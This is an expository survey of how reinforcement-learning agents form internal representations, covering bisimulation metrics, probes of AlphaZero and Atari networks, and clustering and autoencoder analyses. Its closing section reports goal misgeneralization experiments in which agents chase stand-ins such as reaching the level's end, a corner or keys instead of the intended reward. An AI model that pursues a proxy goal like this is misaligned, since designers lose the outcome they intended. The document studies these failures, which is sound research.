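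For example, a robot might earn a reward only when it reaches the door at the end of a hallway. Early in training it has never reached the door, so all its rewards have been zero, and DBC's loss pushes the positions nearest to and furthest from the door towards the same representation. The policy then has no information about where the robot is, which makes it harder to find the reward that would separate those representations. The original bisimulation distance avoids this problem because it compares the true rewards of every action, while DBC compares only the rewards its current policy earns.

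Distances can also grow without limit. If the predicted next representations are further apart than any that the encoder produces, the targets increase and the encoder moves states further apart to match. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevented this by limiting the size of the representations. They countered collapse with an intrinsic reward, which the agent earns when the next representation differs from the predicted one. They also trained the encoder on inverse dynamics, so two successive representations must contain enough information to infer the action the agent took between them.

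The researchers tested the size limit and intrinsic rewards on a version of CartPole that rewarded the agent only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. SAC could solve this task, but DBC struggled. When the researchers added many random numbers to the input, SAC failed too, while their method with both changes succeeded. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, every method without intrinsic rewards scored near zero. DBC with intrinsic rewards but no size limit also failed. In a robot task with sparse rewards and video backgrounds, DBC made no progress, but the modified method learned.

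The remedy helps an agent keep distinctions it needs for its task, but it is less likely to protect the designers' other concepts. Inverse dynamics tends to preserve information about what the agent can influence. For example, a robot can work out that it moved its arm left without knowing whose plate it was holding. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong themselves warn that removing apparently unrelated information could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent hasn't seen before.

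Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, describe earlier remedies for collapse as unstable. They replace the difference in actual rewards with a difference in predicted ones. Their predictor outputs a Gaussian distribution with a minimum spread, and the method compares random samples from it. Two samples will usually differ even when every actual reward is zero, so the expected distance stays above zero. They report better results than recent methods on robot-arm and maze tasks.

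However, a positive distance isn't necessarily useful. If the spread is $\sigma$, two independent samples from the same state differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ on average. The noise prevents total collapse, but it doesn't determine which states should be far apart. The predictor may help more with separating states, because it learns to predict the total reward over several steps. A state shortly before a reward can therefore look different from one that doesn't lead to a reward.

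### Whether the gains have held up

There were already theoretical reasons to doubt that such methods would always remove the background. In *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that the agent observes transitions between images, not between the underlying states, and that the background video causes part of the change from one image to the next. An encoder that learns to predict these changes may therefore learn about the video. They instead train the encoder to predict the rewards that follow a sequence of actions fixed in advance, much like the reward-predictive groups of Lehnert and colleagues. If the agent's own policy chose the actions, it might react to the background, and the rewards would then depend on the background too.

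In the largest recent comparison, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested DBC and four related methods in 370 task configurations, using both images and lists of state variables as input. They measured the agents' total reward and how well each encoder filtered out noise. Two newer methods did best, SimSR with state variables and RAP with images. But SAC, which has no special loss for representations, and DeepMDP, which has no distance loss, were also strong competitors.

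The researchers also examined why the methods worked. Several methods also train the encoder on other objectives, such as predicting its own next representation, so a high score doesn't show that the distance loss helped. SimSR's success with state variables came largely from this self-prediction and from rescaling its representations to a standard length. When the researchers trained encoders with the distance loss alone, it helped only marginally to filter out noise. Rescaling the activations within the network's layers, a common technique unrelated to bisimulation, tended to improve every method.

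The choice of background also affected the results. Luo and colleagues found that the greyscale videos that Fu and colleagues and others had used made the tasks only slightly harder, while random noise in every pixel made them much harder. The videos had greatly reduced Dreamer's performance, probably because Dreamer has to reconstruct them and SAC doesn't. The early results are therefore better evidence against reconstructing busy backgrounds than for using bisimulation distances. They also suggest that leaving out the distance loss may not be enough to protect a distinction that does not affect reward.

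### Noise, future tasks and concepts without a reward

Designers may want to discard a detail that doesn't affect the reward, they may need it later, or they may care about it without ever having rewarded it. The training methods can't distinguish these cases, because they learn from rewards, actions and images, none of which shows what else the designers want.

| Kind of distinction | Example | What the experiments test |
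|---|---|---|
| Noise that designers want gone | The video behind a walking robot | Performance with distracting backgrounds, and sometimes whether a probe can identify the background |
| Needed later for a different reward | An object that a walking robot will have to pick up | Transfer to new tasks that mostly depend on features from the old ones |
| Important to designers but never rewarded | Whether an obstacle is a wall or an occupied car | Not tested |

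The benchmarks mostly test whether an encoder removes noise. Luo and colleagues define noise as a part of the state that changes independently, doesn't respond to the agent's actions and doesn't affect the reward. A background video fits this definition, but the vase in the earlier delivery example doesn't, because the robot can break it. A good score for filtering out noise therefore doesn't show whether an encoder has kept the state of a vase.

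The experiments test encoders only on new tasks that depend on features relevant to the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues froze an encoder trained on a walking robot and successfully reused it for standing and running, which also depend on the robot's posture and movement. They note that the same encoder would not work for picking up objects, because objects do not affect the reward for walking. Likewise, every object in Yamada and colleagues' new robot-arm tasks had appeared in at least one training task. These results show that an agent can reuse features its encoder has kept, but not that it can recover features its encoder has discarded. An agent with a frozen encoder can't recover them, and one that continues to train its encoder needs new experience to do so.

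None of these experiments tests whether an encoder keeps a distinction that designers care about but have never rewarded. The closest is the probe used to identify the background video. The researchers counted its low accuracy as a success, but it would be a failure if the background contained something that mattered to the designers, such as a child walking towards the robot.

### Keeping more than the reward requires

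One remedy is to make the encoder reconstruct its input. The encoder then has to represent whatever is visible, which should help preserve distinctions that nobody thought to reward. Yamada and colleagues' results support this, since their probes could identify the background video perfectly from unsupervised representations. But agents with those representations learned new tasks more slowly, and Dreamer's results show that a busy background can take up a lot of capacity.

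Reconstruction may also miss small details. Images in the cheetah task have 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, and the background video covers 83% of them. In scenes like this, Dreamer used its capacity on the background and failed to capture the robot's outline. A plate's blue rim covering 20 pixels would make up 0.5% of such an image, so a network could draw it in the wrong colour with little effect on its total error.

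In *Focus On What Matters*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the benefits of reconstruction without the distraction of irrelevant detail. Like TIA, their method has separate branches for foreground and background. The foreground branch must support good estimates of action values and contain enough information to identify the agent's actions. The designers also specify roughly what share of the image the foreground should cover. The method alters the training images and teaches the foreground branch to produce the same output as it did for the originals. With the easier video backgrounds, it scored 839 on a CartPole task and 904 on Walker Walk, compared with 718 and 830 for the next-best methods. But when the researchers changed the walker's colour to orange, the foreground branch still drew it in its usual yellow. This is useful if colour is irrelevant to the task, but a dishwashing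 robot trained the same way might draw every plate with the same rim even if the rims differed.

Another remedy is to train on more tasks, so that the encoder learns to keep whatever matters in at least one of them, as in Walsh and colleagues' algorithm. In the robot-arm environment, Yamada and colleagues found that, for a fixed total amount of data, using more tasks with less data for each gave better transfer. Recordings of partly trained agents also produced useful representations, so the data didn't have to come from expert behaviour.

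But every extra task needs its own data and its own reward or demonstrations. Each one can bring back some of the detail the method was meant to remove, so a representation that covers enough tasks may lose much of its efficiency advantage. Designers also have to think of a concept before they can build a task around it.

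## What measurements inside trained networks show

Researchers can also measure how a network already trained with reward arranges states internally. Most of these measurements test whether a concept can be read from the network's internal state. A few experiments change that state and check whether the agent's actions change too, which is evidence about whether the agent uses the concept.

### Early maps and probes

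"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" (2015) includes a map of the states that a deep Q-network (DQN) met in an Atari game, arranged by the network's representation of them. Sotala noted that states of similar value lay close together. However, two screens a moment apart usually look alike and are worth about the same, so a network that responded only to appearance could produce a similar map. States of equal value can also call for different actions, as (2,3) and (3,2) do in Abel's grid world.

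In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes to predict specific game variables, such as the ball's position, the score or the current room, from a network's representation of the screen. They took the labels from the console's memory, which stores each game's state in 128 bytes. To find which bytes hold which variables, they read the source code of 22 games.

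In an appendix, they applied these probes to agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lower when a probe makes wrong predictions or misses cases.

| Game | Agent's average reward | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | PPO agent's network |
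|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Mean of all 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

An untrained network has random weights, but its activity still depends on the screen, so a probe can recover some of the variables. The PPO agent's network scored lower than the untrained one in 20 of the 22 games, tied with it in Asteroids, and scored higher in Tennis.

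Poor play explains some of this. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. But in Pong it won every point, which it could not have done without responding to the ball. The probe's task was probably too strict, because it had to predict the exact value of a byte out of 256 possibilities, whereas playing Pong mainly requires predicting whether the ball will arrive above or below the paddle. Cross and colleagues compared how similar pairs of moments were, a method that counts near matches, and found that a DQN's later layers represented the ball and paddles. Anand and colleagues call their result preliminary and say it needs testing on other policies and models.

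Their main experiments compared methods that learn without reward, and these also missed parts of the game. On screens from the PPO agents' games, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the image scored only 0.14 for the positions of small objects such as balls, hardly better than an untrained network's 0.13. This supports the concern that reconstruction could miss the blue rim on a plate. Another method learned to recognise which later screen follows the current one. In Boxing, it could do this by using the clock. It scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.15 for the opponent's horizontal position.

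Moving the goal is another way to test what a representation has kept. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a small maze, using images that showed the agent's position but not the goal's. They then froze the representation and used it to train a new agent to reach a different goal. With the most common type of network unit, the new agent did worse than one that started from scratch. The representation was reusable when the original training included additional prediction tasks or when the network used a type of unit that is mostly inactive.

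Even then, the representation helped only if a non-linear network turned it into action values. The agent's location must therefore have been in the representation, but in a form that a linear function could not use for the new goal. A linear probe had the same problem with the lamp with two switches.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Probes have been much more successful in chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. Its network takes a position as input and predicts the result of the game and the probability of each move. A search procedure then uses these predictions to look ahead. The only reward is the result of the game, so AlphaZero is rewarded for keeping its king safe only if this helps it win or draw.

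McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, "has the bishop pair" is 1 if the player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. This definition agrees with the one used here for an intended concept. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores positions with hand-written formulas for features such as material, mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins.

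For each concept and each layer, they trained a linear probe on positions from human games. If $z$ is the layer's activity in a position and $c$ is the concept's true value there, the probe for a concept with a range of values minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(w\cdot z_n+b-c_n\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1+\lambda|b|.$$

The first part is the average squared error over $N$ positions. The rest penalises large weights, which makes the probe rely on as few of the layer's 16,384 activations as possible. A probe with so many inputs could fit its training positions by luck, so the researchers scored it on positions not used in training.

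They also ran two controls. In one, they trained the same kind of probe on the network's input, to see how much of a concept can easily be read from the board. In the other, they replaced the concept with random numbers, to check that the probes could not fit just any target.

Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's internal layers than from its input, so the network had partly computed them, though the predictions were usually incomplete. Many concepts became predictable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. When the human concepts were used to predict the network's own evaluation of a position, material was the most important early in training, and king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run developed very similarly.

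This is good evidence that learning from reward alone can make human concepts readable in a network. Several differences could explain why the results are so much better than in Atari. AlphaZero's input already lists the pieces on each square, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise them from an image. Its layers are also large, and the probes for concepts such as mobility get partial credit for close answers. Most importantly, people invented these concepts because they help to win at chess, and AlphaZero's training rewards winning. Chess has very few distinctions that players care about but that don't affect the result, and the control used random numbers, which nobody would care about. The study therefore provides little evidence about concepts that matter to people but not to the reward, such as the neighbour's plates.

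### How much a probe can establish

A network's layers can preserve or lose information from the input, but they cannot add any. Everything that anyone could work out about a chess position is already in the list of pieces. McGrath and colleagues compare this to a picture with its pixels scrambled, or even encrypted, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder for people to understand. When a probe does better on a late layer than on the input, the network has made the concept easier to extract.

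A low probe score is harder to interpret. The network may have lost the information, or may hold it in another layer or in a form a linear probe cannot use. Training a more powerful probe can help distinguish these cases, but the probe may itself compute the concept.

A probe's high score can mislead, since the probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the concept. Chess players start with two bishops and tend to lose them as pieces come off the board, so a probe for the bishop pair could beat chance by estimating how many pieces are left. Testing it on positions with few pieces but both bishops would expose this. The choice of examples matters more generally, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which different sets of examples for the same concept led to inconsistent conclusions.

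Even a perfect probe would not show that the agent uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation. AlphaZero's network might compute mobility at one layer and not use it in later layers, much as the dishwashing robot's network might encode the colour of a plate's rim. Material predicts the network's evaluation, which suggests that AlphaZero uses something like it, but this is still a correlation. To test whether the agent uses a concept, researchers have to change the representation or the situation and watch what the agent does.

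### Chess concepts that players did not have

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has thought of. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong players do not already have. They compared the line of play that its search preferred with weaker lines that the search had rejected, on the assumption that some concept explains the preference. For each candidate concept, they looked for a vector $v$ in the network's activity space:

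$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line and a rejected line, respectively. The vector must score the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Minimising the sum of the vector's absolute entries removes entries that aren't needed for this. If the concept is something to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

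They first tested a simpler version of the method on known concepts, using labelled positions to find a vector for each concept and then checking how often the inequality held for new positions. It held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. A vector unrelated to the concept would satisfy it about half the time.

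The next two tests removed most of the candidates. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested the rest for novelty by comparing how well each vector could be built from the network's activity in AlphaZero's games with how well it could be built from the network's activity in human games. This removed 27.1% of those. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would be left.

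Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, all four got better at finding them. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side. Schut and colleagues also report that strengthening a concept's vector inside the network makes AlphaZero's moves fit the concept better. This is evidence that the network uses the concept, which probing alone cannot provide.

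Four players are a small sample. The novelty test also uses only one collection of human games, so some of these concepts may be known but rare. Still, the results suggest that an agent can learn its designers' concepts along with others they have no names for. Probing AlphaZero for a list of standard chess concepts would find many of them but would not show that the list was incomplete.

### DQN and PPO in the same maze

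The training algorithm also affects what a network represents. Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with DQN and another with PPO to solve a maze that other researchers had used to study mice. An agent must choose between two branches six times to reach the goal, which earns a reward of 1. Both agents saw the maze from above, and their networks were identical except for the output layers.

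After training, the researchers recorded each network's representation of every state and subtracted the average. They then measured the similarity of two states, $i$ and $j$, by the cosine of the angle between their representations:

$$\cos(z_i,z_j)=\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two representations point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers averaged it over symmetric pairs and same-action pairs of states. An MDP homomorphism maps both states in a symmetric pair to the same abstract state, as with two mirror-image dead ends off the same wrong turning. The states in a same-action pair have the same best action.

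The DQN network had similar representations for symmetric pairs but not for same-action pairs, while the PPO network showed the reverse. Both agents solved the maze, so watching them would not have revealed this difference. PPO also trains its network to estimate the value of each state, but its estimates were less accurate than DQN's, and the need to choose actions seems to have been the main influence on the shared layers.

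The two kinds of pairs overlap, which could have confused the comparison. Only 2.4% of all pairs are symmetric, while 30% share a best action. Among the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, so a network that groups symmetric states will make some same-action pairs similar too. But only 5% of the same-action pairs are symmetric, so symmetry cannot explain why PPO makes same-action pairs similar.

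DQN and PPO also differ in that DQN learns repeatedly from stored experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the training objective, Halvagal and colleagues added Deep SARSA, which estimates action values like DQN but learns from current behaviour like PPO. They used a smaller maze, with only four levels of branching, and gave the agent extra guidance towards the goal. Deep SARSA's representations resembled DQN's, so the objective is the likelier cause of the difference between DQN's and PPO's representations. In both DQN and PPO, the characteristic pattern also appeared before performance peaked.

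The experiment doesn't establish that DQN learns to group states by equal action values, as Q\*-irrelevance does. Many symmetric states match only after their actions have been relabelled, so their values for "left" or "up" differ. DQN's output layer computes action values from the representation alone, so a trained DQN must represent these states at least slightly differently to give them different values.

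That difference can be very small. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and two mirror-image states are each ten steps from the goal. Moving towards the goal is worth 0.914 and moving away is worth 0.895, so swapping the two actions changes each value by only 0.019. In a state 40 steps away, the best action is worth 0.676. A network can therefore get most of its action values nearly right by representing only the distance to the goal, which would give mirror-image states similar representations.

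Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that value and symmetry coincide in this maze. Separating them would require a maze with pairs of states that are equally far from the goal but not symmetric, and pairs that have equal values for every action under the original action names. For now, DQN's representation could reflect either symmetry or distance to the goal, and a designer might want either concept or neither.

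A concept may also be readable from a network when average similarity is low. PPO's network, for example, may represent the distance to the goal in a few units. This would hardly affect the cosine, but a probe could still find the distance. The measurements show only which distinctions dominate each representation.

### Other games and a language model

The difference between DQN and PPO was weaker in more complex tasks. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, Halvagal and colleagues compared 500 random states with their mirror images. In both networks, states that called for the same action had similar representations, and states that called for opposite actions had representations that pointed in opposite directions. Only DQN's network also represented mirror images more similarly than random pairs. In Pong, where the mirror image is the screen flipped top to bottom, DQN's network represented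 mirror images slightly more similarly than random pairs, but PPO's did not. PPO's network grouped states by action, but only near its output. These games also have other symmetries, which the test could have missed.

The researchers expected DQN's representations to be more useful in a new game with a similar symmetry. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, then replaced the output layer and moved the agents to another game. The table compares their scores on the new game with those of agents with no earlier training.

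| New game | Earlier game | DQN without | DQN with | PPO without | PPO with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

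Earlier training helped DQN more often than PPO, but most of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and each condition had only three runs. DQN's large loss came when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong, and Halvagal and colleagues point out that these games have different axes of symmetry. But Breakout and Pong also have different axes, and DQN improved slightly when moving between them in either direction. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation. A better test would be to train PPO to represent symmetry and check whether its transfer improves.

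They also gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model released in 2024, written descriptions of a smaller version of the maze. The model's internal activity was similar for places with the same best direction under every description. Activity was more similar for symmetric places than for other places at the same depth mainly when the description was a tree diagram drawn in text characters. This extra similarity disappeared when the description was a shuffled list of connections, even though the list contained the same information. The researchers did not train the model on the maze, so the result provides little evidence about learning from reward. It does show that a concept can be prominent in a network under one description of a task and hard to detect under another.

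### Features in an agent that guesses rules

Similarity scores and probes both start from distinctions the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a network's activity into many features whose meanings no one specifies in advance. Only a few features are active for any one input. Researchers then look for a concept that matches each feature.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The board starts with nine objects that differ in shape, colour, size and position. The agent moves them one at a time into four buckets, numbered 0 to 3, and a hidden rule determines whether each move is accepted. The agent has to clear the board with as few rejected moves as possible. Each episode uses one of two rules, both of which depend only on shape.

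| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so a single move reveals the rule. The trained agent seemed to use this. In one episode under rule 1, it tried a triangle in bucket 2, which is correct only under rule 2. When the game rejected the move, the agent put a triangle in bucket 3 and followed rule 1 from then on. Its weights were fixed by then, so it must have inferred the rule from the history of moves in its input.

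To analyse the agent, Tan and colleagues recorded its internal activity $h$ at the points where it chose a position or a bucket. The autoencoder turns $h$ into a list of features $z$, none of them negative, and then uses $z$ to produce a reconstruction $\hat h$. Its training loss is

$$\lVert\hat h-h\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert z\rVert_1+\alpha\lVert\hat\ell-\ell\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features at zero. In the third, $\ell$ is the agent's list of scores for its possible actions, and $\hat\ell$ is a prediction of that list from the features.

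The researchers counted a feature as matching a concept, such as "the chosen object is a star", if the concept was true in at least 80% of the cases where the feature was active. Recall is how often at least one matching feature was active when the concept was true. Group precision is how often the concept was true when at least one matching feature was active.

| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
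|---|---|---|
| Shape of the chosen object (4) | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket (4) | 1.000 | 0.513 |

Recall for buckets is perfect, but group precision is low. When at least one of a bucket's features was active, the agent chose that bucket only about half the time. If the agent used all four buckets equally often, each bucket's features would be active in about half of all decisions. Group precision can be this low even though every feature is at least 80% precise. Suppose two features are each active ten times and correct eight times. If they are correct in the same eight cases but wrong in different ones, the pair is right eight times out of twelve, a precision of 67%. More features of this kind would add more errors.

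Some individual features had clear meanings. One was active at the start of an episode when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, and these moves succeeded about half the time, as guesses would. Another was active when the agent put a square in bucket 2, which was consistently correct. This second feature seems to combine a shape, a bucket and the knowledge that rule 1 applies. The study gave no overall score for whether the features reveal the rule itself, although the rule is the most interesting hidden variable in the game.

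The study is also a limited test of what reward teaches, because some of the structure could come from imitation. Before any training on reward, the agent learned to imitate successful moves that a program had generated. After this stage, it chose valid positions almost every time and predicted the program's bucket 57.6% of the time. The third term of the autoencoder's loss also favours features that predict the agent's actions. The bucket is part of the action, so the autoencoder's training partly explains why it found features for buckets. The researchers report no scores for an untrained network, which was a revealing control in Atari.

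The agent receives the colour of every object, but neither rule depends on it, so colour would have been the best test of whether the agent's representation keeps distinctions that are irrelevant to reward. Tan and colleagues report scores for shapes and buckets but not for colours, so it is unknown whether the representation still includes colour at the point of decision. A low colour score from this autoencoder would not show that colour is absent, because the autoencoder's loss favours features related to actions. A probe trained directly on $h$ would be a better test.

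### Overriding an agent's groups

Researchers can show that an agent uses a group of states by giving it the number of a different group and observing what it does. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, did this with agents that play Go on a small seven-by-seven board. Prism first trains an ordinary agent, then uses a standard clustering method to sort its representations of positions into 64 groups. A second policy learns to play from the group number alone, which makes the grouping a state abstraction in the strict sense.

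With PPO, the policy that received only group numbers won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent. Pravetz then replaced the group number in each of 500 positions with five others, one at a time. The policy's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases.

Pravetz concludes that the groups cause the agent's behaviour. This is true of the second policy, but it was nearly guaranteed because the group number is that policy's only input. The 69.4% mostly reflects how often two groups lead to different moves. The original agent uses the full representation to choose its moves, and the experiment did not test whether it relies on the same groups.

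In a more informative experiment, Pravetz removed one group at a time by making the policy play a random legal move whenever a position fell into that group. The most common group covered 33.0% of positions, but removing it lowered the win rate only from 100% to 90.6%. Removing a group that covered 15.4% of positions lowered it to 51.8%. No other removal lowered it by more than 9.4 points. How often a group occurs is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters, and a designer checking for dangerous mistakes could easily overlook a rare but important group.

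The same method failed on the Atari game Breakout. The original PPO agent earned 15.1 points per life, but the policy that saw only each state's group earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on how the ball is moving, and that screens in the same group can require opposite moves. The original agent played well using the same representation, so the representation must have contained the information needed to choose the right move, and sorting states into 64 groups by overall similarity removed it.

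Prism also tried to transfer a policy from one agent to another by pairing up their groups, comparing the groups' centres number by number. But there is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to use their 128 numbers in the same way, and the average similarity was close to zero. In the most closely studied pair, the policy transferred with the best matching won 68.8% of games. Random matchings averaged 48.4% and ranged from 0% to 96%, and the difference was not statistically significant. These results are weak evidence that the agents had learned the same concepts.

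It isn't clear that Prism's groups have any human meaning, because Pravetz did not label them or compare them with Go concepts such as stones about to be captured. The groups also vary with the random starting point of the clustering. When he repeated the clustering from different starting points, the agreement between groupings averaged 0.214 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. On another measure the agreement was 0.587, and he argues that the groupings share an underlying structure even though many positions move between groups.

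Another of his agents shows how little winning can reveal about concepts. It had learned by imitating GnuGo, and all the positions it met during play fell into a single group. Its policy therefore had no information about the board, yet it won 98% of its games. On such a small board, GnuGo evidently has a weakness that a fixed way of playing can exploit. The group that mattered so much to the PPO agent might be a sensible Go concept or reflect a similar weakness. Strong players could judge whether the positions in it have anything in common, but Pravetz leaves describing the groups in words to later work.

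## How agents behave when the intended concept and its stand-in come apart

To test whether an agent uses the intended concept, researchers need a stand-in, a feature that always accompanies the concept during training. For the dishwashing robot, the concept was "the neighbour's plate" and the stand-in was "left of the sink". Let $c$ be the concept, $c'$ the stand-in and $D$ the set of states the agent meets in training. If

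$$c(s)=c'(s)\quad\text{for every } s\in D,$$

then an agent that acts on $c'$ earns exactly as much in training as one that acts on $c$. The tester then puts the agent in a state outside $D$ where the two differ and watches what it does.

The delivery robot's groups left out the vase because the reward never depended on it. In most of the experiments below, the reward does depend on the concept, so the true action values for the whole task would separate the relevant states. But the agent learns only from $D$, where distinguishing the concept from its stand-in never earns it more reward.

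### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. But the coin is at the far right of every level, so going right always means going towards the coin.

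Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the end. They then moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because the agents' skills carry over to new levels but the agents pursue something other than the reward.

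An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the test and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the standard agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

The failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the 100,000 training levels. Larger shares reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that even agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

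A little variety in training does not always work so well. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The mouse still relied on location until that region was quite large, even though this reduced its reward in training.

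A stand-in can be a colour as well as a position. In another version of the maze, researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour more than shape. Training had not established which choice was correct.

In another experiment, the stand-in was collecting keys, a useful step towards the rewarded goal of opening chests. Each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the edge of the screen.

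### Distinguishing a wrong goal from incompetence

Low reward alone does not show that an agent is pursuing a stand-in, since it may have stopped acting sensibly altogether. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing two probabilities for the path $\tau$ that the agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

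Here $R$ ranges over possible goals and $d$ over "devices", which are policies that need not pursue any goal. The weights $\eta$ give the prior probability of each goal or device. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under $p_{\text{agt}}$ than under the device distribution, it counts as pursuing the wrong goal.

They calculated these probabilities for paths they had constructed on a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent was 0.9999 for one that went straight to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for one that moved at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation is impractical in a game as large as CoinRun, so the evidence there is less formal, but a character that survives a whole level of traps and enemies is clearly not moving at random.

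### Two stand-ins in one agent

PPO trains a network to output both a policy, which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

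The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there. Instead, the policy took the character through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the policy had learned to go right, even though both used the output of shared layers. The agent may therefore not have learned any single concept in place of the coin.

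### Varied levels and interpretable features

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that these agents' networks did represent the coin, even though the agents ignored it. The researchers trained their own CoinRun agent with PPO for about two billion steps on the original version of the game, where the coin is also always at the end. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found features that responded to buzzsaws, enemies, platform edges and coins.

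At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the network's estimated chance of completing the level rose from 95% to 98% for one step. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin. So the appearance of a coin did affect this agent's value estimate, at least next to a wall. The example doesn't show whether a coin in the middle of a level would have had the same effect.

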